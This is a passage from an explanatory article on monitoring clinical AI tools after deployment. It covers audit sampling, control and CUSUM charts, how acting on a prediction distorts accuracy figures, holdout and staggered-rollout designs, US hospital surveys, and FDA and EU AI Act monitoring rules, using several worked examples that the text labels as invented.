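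Reviewing a sample of cases by hand can reveal errors that nobody has reported. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that software clears without them. The sample has to be large. If one in 200 cleared X-rays was cleared wrongly and radiologists re-read 300, there is a 22% chance that they find no errors (0.995^300 ≈ 0.22). They can find more errors for the same effort by re-reading a larger share of the X-rays with the lowest confidence scores, but their estimate of the overall error rate then has to correct for this.

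Results also need to be broken down by group, such as age, ethnicity or hospital site, because a good average can hide harm to a minority. Problems in small groups take longer to detect. A group with 50 cases a month and a 2% failure rate averages one failure a month, so doubling the rate adds only one more. For small groups, a year of combined data is more informative than monthly figures.

Finally, the organisation needs to decide in advance what result will trigger a review or a pause, and who must act on it. IHI describes organisations that give joint responsibility for each model to a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. One of them should have clear authority to switch the model off, or each may wait for the others to act. But if the tool was preventing deaths, pausing it because of a false alarm removes that protection, and staff who have grown used to the tool may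 be less watchful without it.

### A doubling that a control chart can miss

A control chart plots a rate over time and marks the limits within which chance alone would normally keep it. Suppose a clinic handles 500 cases a month with the help of an AI system, and treatment usually fails in 2% of them. The customary upper limit is three standard errors above the usual rate:

upper limit = 0.02 + 3 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.039

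The limit of 3.9% corresponds to 19.4 failures, so the clinic investigates if it has 20 or more in a month. If the failure rate hasn't changed, that would happen by chance about once in 27 years.

A limit that causes so few false alarms can also miss real changes. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, the clinic will average 20 failures a month, but about 47% of months will have fewer than 20, and the chance of missing the doubling two months in a row is 22%. A rise to 3% is much harder to detect. The number of failures would cross the limit in only 12% of months, so the clinic would take about eight months on average to notice the rise, and by then about 40 additional treatments would have failed.

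Pooling data from several clinics narrows the limits. With four such clinics and a total of 2,000 cases a month, the upper limit falls to 2.9%. If the rate doubled at all four, the pooled rate would almost certainly cross that limit in the first month. But if the rate doubles at only one clinic, the pooled rate rises to 2.5%, and the chance of detecting the change in a given month is about 11%, compared with 53% on the affected clinic's own chart. Clinics therefore need a pooled chart to detect faults in the shared software and separate charts to detect local problems.

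A cumulative chart, known as a CUSUM, adds up small excesses from month to month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites work by Prathapan and colleagues that used such charts to track AI performance. For the clinic above, a version designed to detect a rise from ten failures a month to 15 would be:

new total = previous total + this month's failures − 12.5

The 12.5 is halfway between the two rates. If the total would fall below zero, the clinic resets it to zero, and it investigates when the total passes 10. In this invented run, no month reaches the 20 failures that would trigger the ordinary chart:

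| Month | Failures | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 11.0 (investigate) |

With these settings, false alarms are about as rare as on the ordinary chart, but the clinic would notice a rise to 3% after about five months on average instead of eight. The two charts detect a sudden doubling about equally fast.

Neither chart can show why a rate has changed. A new model version, a flu outbreak and the departure of an experienced nurse could all produce the same pattern. False alarms also become more frequent as an organisation adds charts. If it has 100 charts, each with a 0.3% chance of a false alarm per month, it should expect one about every three months.

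### How a useful alert spoils its own data

Charts of a model's accuracy have a further problem, which is that acting on a prediction can change whether it comes true. Suppose an alert flags 100 of 1,000 hospital patients as likely to die. Without help, 40 of the 100 would die, but staff respond to the alert and save half of those 40:

| Invented example | Nobody acts on the alert | Staff act on the alert |
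|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Deaths among 900 other patients | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged patients who died | 40% | 20% |
| Share of all deaths that the alert had flagged | 69% | 53% |

The alert saved 20 lives, yet both measures of its accuracy got worse. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might withdraw it.

Retraining the model on these records can do more damage. The records show a 20% risk of death for patients like the 100, but only because staff treated them urgently. If the software alerts staff when the predicted risk exceeds 30%, the retrained version will no longer flag such patients. Staff will stop giving them extra attention, and the patients' death rate will return to about 40%. The next retraining would restore the alert, but only after those deaths.

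A low accuracy score after deployment is therefore ambiguous on its own. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a test in which Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63, far below the advertised figure, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues point out in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) that a result like this could mean that a model transfers poorly to new hospitals, or that doctors were already using it to prevent the outcomes it predicts.

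As one remedy, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend building models that predict what will happen to a patient with and without a given treatment. This requires records of who received the treatment and a way to adjust for why they received it, since doctors tend to treat the sickest patients first.

### When a harmful prediction comes true

The opposite case, in which a model stays accurate but its use harms patients, is more dangerous because the accuracy figures look normal. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will live another six months, then treats only the patients with better prospects, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital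 withholds it from the patients who would have benefited.

The following numbers are invented. Before the model, all 200 patients had radiotherapy. Afterwards, only those with slow-growing tumours did.

| Alive after six months | Before the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| The model's score | 0.60 | 0.71 |

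The score measures how well the model ranks patients, on the same scale as the sepsis model's score. It went up even though twenty more patients died within six months. The model had predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do badly, and the decision not to treat them made that prediction more accurate.

A calibration check would have given a warning here, because the model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, deploying it either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated after deployment. Fewer deaths than predicted suggest that the model is helping, and more deaths suggest that it is doing harm, but drift could produce either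 pattern.

The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a simplified case in which the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but this case is enough to show that stable accuracy does not guarantee safety. The researchers conclude that hospitals should monitor changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes, and they consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test.

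### Keeping a comparison after launch

Organisations usually lose their comparison group when everyone gets the tool. Three arrangements can preserve one, at least for a while.

In a silent run, the software processes live cases but nobody sees its output. The predictions therefore can't affect the outcomes, and the accuracy figures are free of the distortions described above. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for patients recovering from surgery, adds that a silent run can test whether the data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would face. A silent run can't show whether the alerts would help anyone. A hospital can also run a new version silently beside the old one before switching over.

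In a staggered rollout, sites get the tool in random order, and the sites still waiting serve as the comparison group. The comparison ends when the last site gets the tool, so it cannot detect a harm that begins a year later, when patients or software have changed.

In a random holdout, the organisation leaves the tool switched off for a small random share of cases, say 10%, for as long as it uses the tool. These cases show what happens without the AI, and their records are also suitable for retraining because no alert has altered the outcomes. If staff apply what they learn from the alerts to every patient, holding out whole teams is better.

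Small holdouts are imprecise. Suppose the clinic with 500 cases a month holds out 10% of them for a year, and the failure rate is 2.0% without the AI and 1.5% with it:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.0196 / 600 + 0.0148 / 5,400) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The benefit is only half a point, so this clinic could not detect it. If 20 such clinics combined their data, the margin would shrink to about 0.26 points, small enough to detect the benefit. Holding out whole teams would require more data, for the same reason trials that randomize clinicians need more patients.

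Software and security teams can use the same designs. A software company could randomly exempt some code changes from AI review and compare how often exempt and reviewed changes cause outages. A security team could randomly choose which alerts the AI ranks and have analysts work through the rest in the usual order, since it could hardly ignore a known intrusion to get a comparison.

### Withholding a tool that seems to work

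The objection to a holdout is that it denies some people a tool the organisation believes will help them. A doctor who thinks an alert saves lives may feel unable to leave it off for one patient in ten, especially if those patients never agreed to be in an experiment.

The usual reply is that the belief may be wrong, as it was with the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats. The 20 clinics above see 120,000 cases a year, so a 10% holdout covers 12,000. If the AI prevents five failures per 1,000 cases, using it in the holdout cases too would prevent about 60 more failures a year. If the AI instead causes five per 1,000, using it in every case causes 600 a year. Those failures could continue for a long time, because a rise in the failure rate from 2.0% to 2.5% rarely crosses the limit on a clinic's monthly chart.

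Withholding an AI system from some patients for comparison is easiest to justify when the evidence for the system is uncertain. After a large trial has shown fewer strokes or deaths, withholding the same system from similar patients becomes hard to justify, and a hospital could compare the new version with the previous one instead of with no system. A staggered rollout raises fewer objections because few organisations can install a system everywhere on the same day, so some sites have to wait anyway. In any of these designs, the organisation can tell patients about the comparison, let clinicians override it in an emergency, and end it once the results are clear.

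### What hospitals do

Many American hospitals now have AI systems to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. The share using generative AI more than doubled in a year, to 77%, mostly because of software that writes notes from recorded consultations.

Many hospitals check their predictive AI, but the checks are often incomplete. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Well-resourced health systems did so more often than rural hospitals and those serving poor areas. In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated or monitored at least some of it after deployment, and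 58% said they had done so for most or all of it.

These figures are weak evidence about outcomes. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked about accuracy, bias and "postimplementation monitoring", so a hospital could answer yes without counting any deaths or readmissions. The answers are also self-reported. According to IHI, most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews because no ready-made tools exist for tracking performance continuously and by patient group.

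Even leading hospitals are still developing their methods for monitoring AI. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms that the Mayo Clinic has developed and deployed since 2019. The team increased its monitoring of them only recently, and found few published accounts of practical experience.

### What regulators require

The FDA has so far asked for monitoring mainly in general terms. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance under which manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The agency has also asked the public how to measure performance in real use, and Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the topics, which include clinical outcomes and user feedback. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's priorities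 for 2026 include new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance, but that these have not yet appeared. Meanwhile, the agency has relaxed its oversight of tools whose recommendations clinicians can check for themselves.

The frameworks' choice of metrics will matter a great deal. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that earlier FDA principles and a European Medicines Agency paper both focused on predictive performance. The imaginary radiotherapy model would have passed a check of how well it ranked patients.

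Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on how their systems perform (*Chapter IX*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The purpose is to find out when a system needs correcting. The article doesn't require providers to compare the results with what would have happened without the system.

This duty began to apply to AI in regulated products on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, since the July amendment did not postpone Article 72 itself. But regulators may have little basis for enforcing it until the postponed rules that define high-risk systems take effect in 2027 and 2028.

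The amendment also made the duty more flexible. According to Steptoe, the European Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a template by September 2, 2027. Providers must still have a plan.

Many existing systems may be exempt from the monitoring duty. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Other providers could therefore avoid the duty by leaving an old model largely unchanged, although ageing models particularly need monitoring for drift.

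Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have duties under Article 26, which requires them to monitor the systems' operation and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is long enough to investigate most sudden failures, but an interval cancer can take two years to appear. A screening programme that deleted its logs after six months could no longer check what the AI had advised about women later diagnosed with cancer.
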